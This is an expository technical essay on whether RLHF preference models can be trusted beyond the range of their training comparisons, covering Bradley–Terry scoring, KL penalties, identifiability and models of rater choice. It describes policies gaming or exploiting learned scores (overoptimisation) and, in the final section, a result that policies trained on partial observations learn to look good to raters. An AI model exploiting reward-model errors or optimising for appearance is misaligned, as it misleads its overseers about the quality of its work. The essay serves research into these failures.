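# When can a preference model be trusted beyond the range of its training comparisons?

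## Background: comparisons, preference models and what counts as their range

A preference model, often called a "reward model" in the literature, is a function that gives each behaviour of an AI system a numerical score. Developers fit it to comparisons, which are human judgements about which of two behaviours is better, and then train the system to score highly. The behaviour may be a robot's movement, a stretch of play in a video game or a chatbot's answer. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. The true reward is the quality that developers hope the comparisons reveal, as distinct from the model's score.

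A preference model would have little value if it worked only on behaviours people had already compared. Developers want a system that behaves better than those examples, so they use the model to score behaviours that nobody has judged. Whether they can rely on these scores depends on how the new behaviours differ from the compared ones and on what the scores are used for.

### From comparisons to a trained system

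Most later work follows the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Describing it requires a few terms. A policy is the rule a system acts by, which assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. Running a policy for a while produces a sequence of observations and actions called a trajectory. If each step earns some reward, the return is the total reward over the trajectory (some definitions give later steps less weight). Language models usually get a simpler treatment, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole answer is one action, and the return is the score of that answer.

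In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They chose the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, typically in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to score each moment so that the clips' total scores predicted the contractors' choices. At the same time, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted a policy by trial and error to maximise the reward the network predicted. The researchers trained a simulated hopping robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

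The step from choices to scores rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the odds of preferring A to B grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose summary A has a reward of 2 and summary B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the odds are $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, and people should choose A about 73% of the time. If A had a reward of 4, the odds would be about 20 to 1, and people should choose A about 95% of the time. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under its rewards. Each comparison raises the chosen behaviour's reward and lowers the rejected one's, with a larger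 change when the current rewards predicted the wrong choice.

The formula is more a convenience than a theory of human judgement. Christiano and colleagues had to add the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation in which the score represents whatever the raters were responding to in the behaviours they saw.

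Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. Their steps are still standard. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists them as training a language model that can follow instructions, collecting comparisons to fit a preference model, and optimising the language model against the preference model's scores. These steps are now a smaller part of the whole, because developers also train language models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that uses the preference model only at the end. It comes last because its score is the one most open to gaming, and a late stage gives the language model less time to learn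 to exploit it. That stage still raised the model's win rate on a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. Preference models are thus left to score the tasks that no program can check, where a mistaken score is also hardest to notice.

### Why training moves the policy away from the compared behaviours

Optimising a policy against the preference model's scores means searching for behaviours that score higher than the policy's initial ones. If the search succeeds, the policy begins to produce behaviours that were rare or absent in the training comparisons. Developers intend this change. But a behaviour can score highly either because it is good or because the preference model errs in its favour, and the search reinforces both.

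For this reason, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for straying from the starting policy. They measure the straying by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It is $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), when the new policy drops half of the old one's answers, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid", where r is the learned score.

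The penalty limits the movement but does not stop it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy that best balances score against penalty. Each answer's probability under this policy is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of score makes an answer about 22,000 times more probable relative to its rivals, even if the answer got that point by mistake.

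Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to calculate a score from a policy. This led to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate preference model. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to the starting policy and lowers that of rejected answers. The size of an answer's gain serves as its score. A DPO policy therefore contains an implicit preference model, and there are the same doubts about how well it judges answers outside its training comparisons.

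In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the KL divergence from the starting policy grew throughout reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. Drawing $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeping the one the preference model scores highest stays closer to that policy. Its divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for a thousand answers and only about 10 for sixty thousand.

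Even a very large set of comparisons may not keep a preference model accurate as the policy's answers change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. When no setting of the preference model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, which is surely the normal case, training can only find the setting that best fits the answers people compared. That setting is generally not the best one for the answers the policy gives later, even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

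One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, which sometimes helps a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. In the summarisation task of Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. But fresh comparisons brought no real benefit in the same paper's tasks of continuing a text in a cheerful or a descriptive style. Old comparisons evidently remain useful for longer in some tasks than in others. Even when new comparisons arrive regularly, the preference model still has to score behaviours that nobody has judged between one batch and the next.

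Drift does not always do damage, either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a training run in which a judge's scores stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the answers' true accuracy for all 100 steps, even though the small language model being trained kept changing its answers. The evidence is good because an answer key covered all 25,600 answers, but developers most need preference models for tasks without one.

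### Four ways to be out of range

Researchers use "out of range" for four kinds of behaviour, often without saying which they mean: behaviour that is better than anything compared, behaviour the data could never have contained, behaviour the data could have contained but hardly ever would, and behaviour that combines familiar parts in a new way. A village baking contest can illustrate the differences. The entrants are beginners, the rules allow only wheat flour, and a judge tastes the loaves two at a time. An apprentice watches and tries to learn to predict the judge's choices.

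One day a professional enters. She uses the same flour and recipe as everyone else, but her timing is better, and her loaf is better than any the apprentice has seen judged. It lies above the quality range, the span of true reward from the worst to the best behaviour compared in training. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) addresses this situation. Policies trained from rankings of poor demonstrations were often more than twice as good as the best demonstration.

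Suppose someone brings the apprentice a rye loaf. The contest rules exclude rye, so the contest would never provide an example, however long it ran. The loaf is outside the support, the set of behaviours (or parts of behaviours) that the training data could contain. More data of the same kind would not help the apprentice, who needs either a different kind of data or an assumption about how rye relates to wheat.

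The rules do allow olives, but only one entrant in five hundred uses them, so the apprentice may have seen one olive loaf or none. An olive loaf is inside the support but rare, and a longer contest would help, though slowly. Theorists use the term coverage for how well the data represent what a target policy will produce. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) ties the number of comparisons a learner needs to coverage.

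Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so strictly speaking no answer lies outside the support of its own samples. But an answer can be within the support and still be too rare to appear in any realistic sample. Stiennon and colleagues trained one policy to a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. Getting that far by drawing answers from the starting policy and keeping the top-scoring one would have taken about $10^{109}$ draws. This comparison is only rough, since Gao and colleagues caution that KL divergence is a poor yardstick across methods, because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score nor quality. The argument about support also covers only answers, not prompts, so drawing prompts from a collection of Reddit posts will never produce a newspaper article.

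Lastly, the apprentice has seen seeded loaves and sourdough loaves but never a seeded sourdough, which is a new combination of familiar features. If the judge's liking for seeds simply adds to her liking for sourdough, he can work out how much she will like it. If wet dough makes the seeds soggy, he will get it wrong, and nothing he has seen will have warned him. Christiano and colleagues relied on this kind of addition. Their raters compared clips of a second or two, the network learned a reward for each moment, and the policy then maximised the total reward over much longer runs that no rater had compared.

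A behaviour can be out of range in one of these ways and well within range in another. A bad rye loaf is outside the support but inside the quality range, and the apprentice may misjudge it even though he has tasted plenty of worse bread. An ordinary olive loaf is out of range only in being rare. The professional's loaf is inside the support only if a lucky beginner could bake one like it. The seeded sourdough is outside the support if one counts whole loaves but inside it if one counts ingredients, and it may be better or worse than anything in the contest.

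Being better than the training examples is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to the risk of extrapolation. Suppose each demonstration in a video game contains two good moves, and a new policy strings together ten. Its return may be five times that of the best demonstration, although every moment of its play looks like something the raters have seen. Scoring it correctly requires only that rewards add up. But a chatbot's answer in an unfamiliar format may be no better than the training answers and still get a very wrong score.

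### Three things to trust a preference model for

The least demanding use of a preference model is to rank two new behaviours. Developers test this by checking how often the model gives the higher score to the behaviour people prefer, on comparisons held out of training. Stiennon and colleagues trained preference models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model's rankings matched raters' preferences on 66.5% of the news comparisons, and the raters agreed with one another on 66.9%, so the model ranked the new summaries about as well as another rater would have.

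Finding the best behaviour, however, depends on the top of the ranking rather than on the average pair. Suppose a preference model ranks a hundred loaves perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only the 99 pairs involving that loaf wrong, out of 4,950, so its accuracy is 98%. Yet anyone who uses it to pick the best loaf gets the worst one. Conversely, a model that scores the best loaf highest and the others at random orders only about 51% of pairs correctly but always picks the best loaf.

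*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies the standard way of fitting scores under the Bradley–Terry assumption, with a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. As comparisons accumulate, the estimated reward converges to the true one in the directions that the data cover. But for any number of comparisons, there is a problem in which a policy that always takes the top-scored action falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward. This happens because scores are unreliable for actions that seldom appear in the data, and picking the highest score tends to select the action whose reward is most overestimated.

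The most demanding use of a preference model is to measure how much better one behaviour is than another. Developers sometimes need this, because a ranking of answers does not settle whether a policy that always gives a decent answer beats one that alternates between excellent and useless, and because the KL penalty weighs points of score against distance from the reference policy. But comparisons only provide information about differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, which is why Gao and colleagues shifted their scores to a common zero before comparing preference models. Rafailov and colleagues make the stronger point that adding a different amount for each prompt still leaves the predicted choices between answers to the same prompt unchanged. A poem that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 3, since they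 answer different prompts.

Large differences in score are hard to measure, even between two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the worse answer about once in 400 comparisons when the gap is 6 points, and about once in 1,100 when it is 7. Telling these gaps apart takes thousands of judgements of the same pair, and accidental errors in just one of every hundred judgements would hide the difference.

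A preference model can do well at one of these uses and badly at another, so no single test covers them all. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a preference model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, by its calibration (whether people choose an answer as often as the scores predict) and by the behaviour of the policy that results. Roughly, accuracy tests whether the model ranks answers correctly, calibration tests whether it correctly predicts how much better one answer is than another, and the policy's behaviour tests whether the model can be used to find the best answer. Each result applies to the behaviours tested, but a policy still in training will soon produce others.

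The question is whether a preference model trained on comparisons among behaviours of a certain quality and kind can order new behaviours that are out of range in a stated sense, find the best of them, or measure how much better they are. If it can, the next question is which assumption made that possible and whether anyone could have checked it beforehand. An answer has to account both for policies that were trained on rankings of poor demonstrations and surpassed every one of them, and for other policies that kept gaining score while the true reward fell, which is known as overoptimisation.

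## What comparisons leave undetermined even with unlimited data

A preference model can score a behaviour wrongly because its developers collected too few comparisons, or because several reward functions fit the comparisons equally well and training produced a wrong one. More comparisons of the same kind reduce the sampling error but don't help determine which of those reward functions is right.

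### Sampling error and ambiguity

In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, the economist Charles Manski (1992) separates statistical inference, which deals with what can be concluded from a limited sample, from identification, which deals with what could be concluded from an unlimited one. He argues that larger samples make the conclusions researchers already draw more precise, but that new kinds of conclusion require different data or further knowledge of the subject.

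Molinari (2020) reviews partial identification methods in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. These methods centre on the identified set, which contains every value of the unknown quantity that could have produced the same distribution of data under the stated assumptions. For a preference model, the unknown is the reward function, so the identified set contains all the reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. Partial identification means reporting what holds for every member of this set instead of picking one.

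Manski's original example was a survey of homeless people. Researchers wanted to know what share had a home six months later, but could not find everyone again. The same reasoning works for a chatbot. Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's. English prompts make up 80% of the total, and on these raters prefer the new answers 60% of the time. Nobody judges the other 20%. If the new chatbot's win rate on those prompts is $u$, its overall win rate is

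$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times u.$$

We know only that $u$ lies between 0 and 1, so the overall win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. A million more English judgements would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 20 points wide.

Developers could get a single figure by assuming that the win rate is the same in every language, but the English judgements can't test that assumption. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) uses the term "law of decreasing credibility" for the principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A range can still be enough to answer a question. If the new chatbot had won 70% of the English comparisons, its overall win rate would be at least 56%, so people would prefer it overall whatever the results in the other languages.

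### A new behaviour with no link to the old ones

The chatbot's range was fairly narrow because only a fifth of the prompts were unjudged. For a single behaviour outside the support of the training comparisons, all the evidence is missing.

Let $C$ be the set of behaviours that raters compare, and let $r$ be a reward function that fits their choices. For a behaviour $z$ outside $C$, let $r'$ be a function that equals $r$ on $C$ and $t$ at $z$. The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the rewards of the two behaviours compared, and raters never compare $z$. So $r'$ gives every choice the same probability as $r$ does, and it fits any amount of data equally well. Since $t$ can be any number, $z$ may rank above everything in $C$, below everything, or anywhere between. The rewards of two behaviours outside $C$ can be set separately, so the data don't determine their order either.

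In the baking contest, rye could be the judge's favourite bread or the one she hates most, and testing the apprentice on more wheat loaves would not reveal which. Held-out comparisons drawn from the same source involve only members of $C$, where $r$ and $r'$ are identical, so both functions get the same accuracy, and even a near-perfect result is compatible with any score for the rye.

The argument assumes only that the rewards of the behaviours in $C$ place no constraint on the reward of $z$. It fails if, for example, the reward is a weighted sum of features that $z$ shares with them. But the constraint has to be fairly strong. Manski considers the mild assumption that outcomes vary continuously, so that sufficiently similar cases have similar outcomes. This does not help, because it does not limit how much the outcome may change between the new case and the nearest observed one. Stronger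 assumptions, such as a straight-line relationship, do yield predictions. A test can reveal that they are wrong where there are data, but Manski notes that a failure only outside the support is "inherently not detectable" without new data from there.

A trained network still gives $z$ a single score. Under the argument's premise, that score comes from the network's design and training procedure, and the comparisons provide no evidence for it.

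### Order and size

Within the range of the training comparisons, what the data determine depends on how raters make mistakes. A judge who never makes mistakes would rank loaf C above loaf B and loaf B above loaf A whether the rewards for A, B and C were 0, 1 and 100 or 0, 99 and 100. That order is enough to pick the best loaf, but not to choose between an oven that always produces B and an unreliable one that produces A or C with equal chance. The unreliable oven's average reward is 50 in both cases, which is far better than B if B's reward is 1 and far worse if it is 99.

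Noisy comparisons turn out to be more informative than faultless ones, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward widens, so their frequency measures the gap. If people choose A over B with probability $p$, then

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

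This measurement depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If raters picked the worse loaf one time in ten, however much worse it was, their choices would again show only the order of the loaves. Whether people's mistakes follow the formula is a separate question.

Even under the formula, the unit of reward is a convention. If the differences in reward were half as large and raters were twice as consistent, they would make the same choices. Changing the unit does not affect which policy has the highest expected reward, but it does change the weight of the KL penalty relative to the score.

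Faultless comparisons can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards too, if the behaviours are sequences of steps. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, one action earns 1 and another earns $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Taking the first action twice also earns $1+\gamma$, so a faultless judge rates it equal to taking the second action once, which fixes the ratio of their rewards. In another of their examples, only the opening step earns anything, and the comparisons show only that its reward is positive.

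### Chains of comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model can determine the difference in score between two behaviours that raters never compared directly. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by 1 point. A therefore scores 2 points higher than C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time.

Statisticians represent the comparisons as a comparison graph, in which each behaviour is a point and a line joins every pair that raters compare. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that if a chain of lines connects every point to every other, the data determine all the scores once we fix a zero, for instance by requiring the scores to sum to zero. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) mentions in passing that if the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece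 needs its own zero.

Suppose two villages hold separate baking contests, and a model scores the loaves using only comparisons within each village. Adding 50 to every score in one village changes none of the predicted choices within either contest, so the comparisons don't determine whether that village's loaves are all better than the other's, all worse, or overlap with them in quality. Judges could settle how the two sets of scores line up by comparing one loaf from each village often enough. Similarly, placing a new and better class of behaviour on the same scale as the old behaviours requires comparing a few examples of it with them.

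A preference between A and C that is inferred from comparisons of A with B and B with C is only as reliable as the formula used to combine them. As long as nobody compares A with C directly, the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce any preference rates for A over B and B over C, so these data cannot contradict it. If raters then compare A with C and prefer A only 60% of the time, when the model predicted a higher rate, no set of scores fits all three rates.

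*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the formula does not hold, training converges to the closest set of rates that the formula allows, giving most weight to the pairs that appear most often. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs somebody chose to collect. In the paper's simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the formula held and by 6.6 when it did not.

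With a limited sample, linking all the items through comparisons is not enough to produce an estimate. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that an estimate exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If one loaf has won all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so the data set no upper limit on its score. The best behaviours are the most likely to be undefeated. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) cites a sufficient condition for when raters compare every pair, which requires enough comparisons and a small enough spread of scores. Strictly speaking, this is sampling error, because under the formula even the best loaf eventually loses, but a loaf 12 points ahead of its opponent loses only about once in 160,000 comparisons.

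The way developers choose pairs can also weaken the links. One method samples $N$ answers and pairs the best with another, independently sampled answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) finds that as $N$ grows, the graph approaches a star, with the best answer at the centre and hardly any comparisons among the rest. If developers instead pair the best of one batch with the worst of another, the graph shrinks towards a single edge, and the data determine little beyond the difference in score between the best and worst answers.

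Pukdee and colleagues measure how tightly a set of training comparisons constrains a model's scores on the answers it will have to judge. They take two candidate score functions and divide their average squared disagreement about the training pairs by the variance of their disagreement over the test answers to each prompt. The connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. When it is near zero, two candidates can differ widely on the test answers while barely differing on the training comparisons.

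The researchers trained simple preference models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The two datasets that emphasise safety had low connectivity to these requests (3.3 and 0.9, in units of 10⁻⁴), and their models reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. A third dataset had a connectivity of 15.1, and its model reached 78.4% even though it separated answers by smaller margins. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs did best, with 82.2% accuracy, a connectivity of 9.0 and the widest margins. These results are modest support for the idea that connectivity matters in practice, because they cover only four datasets and another preference model supplied the test labels.

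### The missing zero

Raters of language models compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparison graph has at least one separate piece for every prompt, and each piece has its own arbitrary zero. The difference in zeros between prompts does no harm when the aim is to find the best answer to each prompt. In the formula for the best penalised policy, adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities.

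Comparing answers to the same question doesn't determine how good they are overall, which matters when deciding whether an answer is good enough. Suppose four answers to a question about a drug dose are all dangerously wrong, and four answers to a question about gardening are all excellent. If the gaps in quality within each group are the same, the comparisons will be the same too, and the least dangerous dose may get the same score as the best gardening tip. A rule such as "show the answer only if it scores above 3" would then treat them alike.

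Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, run into this problem when they train a policy to serve one group of people as well as possible while keeping another group's average reward above a minimum. Adding a different constant to the second group's rewards for each prompt leaves its preferences unchanged but moves its average relative to the minimum. The minimum is therefore meaningless until someone specifies where zero is on the reward scale. An alternative is to require a certain improvement over the starting policy, since the constants cancel in the difference. As they point out, this is a different requirement, and a policy could meet it just by improving on a terrible starting policy.

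Another solution is to have raters judge single answers against fixed standards as well as comparing answers, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). The paper models people's opinions of an answer as a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread, and two standards are enough to determine both. If 84% of judgements place an answer above a "usable" mark and 50% place it above a "good" mark, the mean is at the good mark and the standard deviation is the distance between the two marks. This supplies the missing zero point, but only for prompts and answers that the training data covers.

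### Which ambiguities change the best policy

An ambiguity is harmless if every member of the identified set leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues examine when this holds for policies that act over many steps in an environment with finitely many states, where each transition from one state to another by some action earns a reward. For each type of data, they list the changes to the reward function that would leave even unlimited data unchanged, and check whether those changes can alter the best policy.

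Take Bradley–Terry comparisons between complete trajectories that begin in a starting state. One change that leaves them untouched is potential shaping. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with the same value $k$ for all starting states, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, all the additions cancel except the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0) = -k.$$

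Every return falls by $k$, so the differences between returns stay the same. This is roughly like giving a cleaning robot 5 points when it enters the kitchen and taking them away when it leaves. The rewards for single steps are quite different, but the best policy is the same.

The other change is to give arbitrary rewards to transitions that are unreachable from any starting state. The policy never makes these transitions, so their rewards don't affect its behavior. The table compares the main types of data.

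| Unlimited data | Reward changes that leave the data unchanged | Can they alter the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible fragments of trajectories | Any change to impossible transitions | No |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of all complete trajectories | Potential shaping; any change to unreachable transitions | No |
| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories | The same, and a change of unit | No |
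| Faultless comparisons of all possible fragments | A change of unit; any change to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of step rewards and keeps zero at zero | Yes, in some environments |

These results are encouraging because they mean comparisons can be ambiguous about the reward and still determine the best policy. But they assume a wider range of comparisons than raters usually make. The proof for fragments finds the reward of a single step by comparing it with an empty fragment, which has no steps and a return of zero. Real raters usually compare clips of similar length, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

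If all clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison, but it can change the best policy. For example, if a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit, the best policy is to leave quickly. If 2 points are added to every step, the robot earns 1 point for each step it stays, so the best policy is never to leave. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work.

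### When raters compare only weak behaviour

The results in the table also assume that raters can compare every possible trajectory, good or bad, as often as necessary. The proof for complete trajectories compares all of them with one reference trajectory and calculates each difference in return from the choice frequencies. This calculation is impossible for a trajectory that nobody compares. If the comparisons cover only beginners' attempts, they do not constrain the reward on any transition that beginners never make, and a better policy may well make those transitions.

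In a hypothetical game with three doors, beginners only ever take the left door, which has a return of 1, or the middle door, which has a return of 2. Raters prefer the middle door 73% of the time. These comparisons would be the same whether the right door had a return of 10 or −10, but the best policy takes the right door in the first case and the middle door in the second. Even unlimited comparisons of beginners' play establish only that the middle door is better than the left.

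The same difficulty arises when a preference model is used in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states there are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. For example, if a robot is trained in a simulation where glasses cannot break, its learned reward for breaking one could take any value.

Even if every step appears somewhere in the data, comparisons may not determine what each step is worth. Suppose beginners in another game either grab a coin and trip an alarm, or do neither. Comparisons show that doing both is worth 1 point more than doing neither. The coin could be worth 3 and the alarm −2, or the coin −1 and the alarm 2. A skilled player who can take the coin without tripping the alarm gains 3 points in the first case and loses 1 in the second.

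Suppose that a few especially clumsy beginners trip the alarm and miss the coin, and that comparisons place their runs 2 points below runs that do neither. If the two rewards add, the alarm must be worth −2 and the coin 3. The skilled player's run is then 2 points better than the best run in the data, which we could work out only from comparisons with runs worse than any before. But the comparisons would look the same if the coin were worthless without the alarm.

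## What a rater's choice measures: outcome, decision or appearance

The reasoning about the coin and the alarm assumed that raters add up what a player earned. But raters may prefer a run because the player made sensible moves and had bad luck, or because they didn't notice the alarm. Inferring reward from a comparison therefore requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how the probability of each choice depends on the rewards of the two behaviours and the rater's beliefs. Different choice models can fit the same comparisons of weak behaviour but differ on strong behaviour.

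The following chess example builds on one in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024). Raters compare short clips of beginners' games. Every clip starts with both queens on the board and ends well before the game does. Raters favour clips in which White takes Black's queen. They may value the capture itself at 3 points, or they may value only winning and think a capture improves White's prospects by the equivalent of 3 points. Under either explanation, they would choose one clip over another with the same probability. But a strong player may pass up the queen to force checkmate, which is a mistake under the first explanation and excellent play under the second.

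### Three accounts of a rater's choice

Most work follows Christiano and colleagues in assuming that raters judge the reward collected within a clip, known as its partial return. With the clips' totals as the rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_A r - \sum_B r\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters judge how far each decision fell short of the best one. Let $V^*(s)$ be the reward that a perfect player could expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have certain outcomes, a clip's regret is

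$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_A r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

and the probability of preferring A is $\sigma(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))$. Perfect play has zero regret, and each mistake adds the reward it cost. When chance plays a part, the formula compares each action's expected result with that of the best action, so bad luck adds no regret.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that raters judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, $\sum_A r + V(s_{\text{end}})$. This is the total reward in the clip plus $V$, the rater's own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward that will follow.

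Suppose a robot in a corridor is five steps from the exit and loses 1 point per step. In clip A it takes two steps towards the exit, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| What the rater judges | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | 0 | −4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct beliefs | −5 | −9 | 98% |
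| Bootstrapped return, if the rater wrongly believes there is another exit three steps behind the robot's starting point | −5 | −3 | 12% |

In the last case, a learning algorithm that is given the real map, and treats the rater as knowing it too, can fit the choice of B only by placing a nonexistent reward behind the robot. An algorithm that fits $r$ and $V$ separately can attribute the choice to a mistaken belief. Marklund and Van Roy tested such an algorithm with two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-cell grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same cell, because the rater's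 expectations then cancelled out.

Knox and colleagues compared the first two accounts with people's choices. They taught participants the rules and rewards of a small delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. On held-out comparisons, the regret formula typically gave the clip people chose a probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The regret formula led to near-optimal policies more often than partial return when training sets were small, but both formulas led to near-optimal policies when the sets were large. The regret formula's advantage is modest, and these participants knew the rewards, unlike people who rate a chatbot's answers.

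### Where partial return cannot identify the reward

Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can leave the best policy undetermined in three cases, even with unlimited comparisons.

Raters who never make mistakes can reveal more by judging decisions than by judging outcomes, because their judgments of outcomes reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, and a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9, yet in both cases winning ranks first, the safe action second and losing last. Raters who judge decisions would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it lost, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the gamble won. Their choices therefore reveal the best policy.

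Another case is a task that can end after different numbers of steps, like the robot's search for an exit. There, adding a constant to every step's reward changed the best policy but didn't change any of the comparisons. The researchers found that partial return performed very badly in such tasks unless they added a correction. Regret avoids the problem because a constant that changes the best action also changes which clips contain mistakes.

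The last case is clips of a single step, which are not enough to infer the discount factor $\gamma$. They may show that one action earns 1 point now and another leads to 2 points a step later, but waiting is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Comparisons of chatbot answers usually treat each answer as a single step, so they do not show how to weigh the answer's own value against its effect on the rest of the conversation.

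A rater who judges a beginner's clip by regret is comparing it with perfect play, so regret seems to offer a way to learn beyond the range of the comparisons. Knox and colleagues prove that if raters choose this way, comparisons of every possible clip determine the best policies. But the proof finds the best actions from the clips with zero regret, so the comparisons have to include flawless play. Raters also have to recognise flawless play, which the researchers acknowledge is less likely when raters lack expertise.

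### When raters see only part of what happened

All three accounts assume that raters see what the policy did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption. A rater sees evidence $o$, such as a log file, and believes that each possible course of events $s$ occurred with probability $B(s \mid o)$. She judges the behaviour by its expected return under that belief,

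$$G_{\text{apparent}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is the true return. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with this quantity in place of the true return, and the evidence depends only on what happened, standard training on unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return. The policy that scores highest is then the one whose behaviour looks best.

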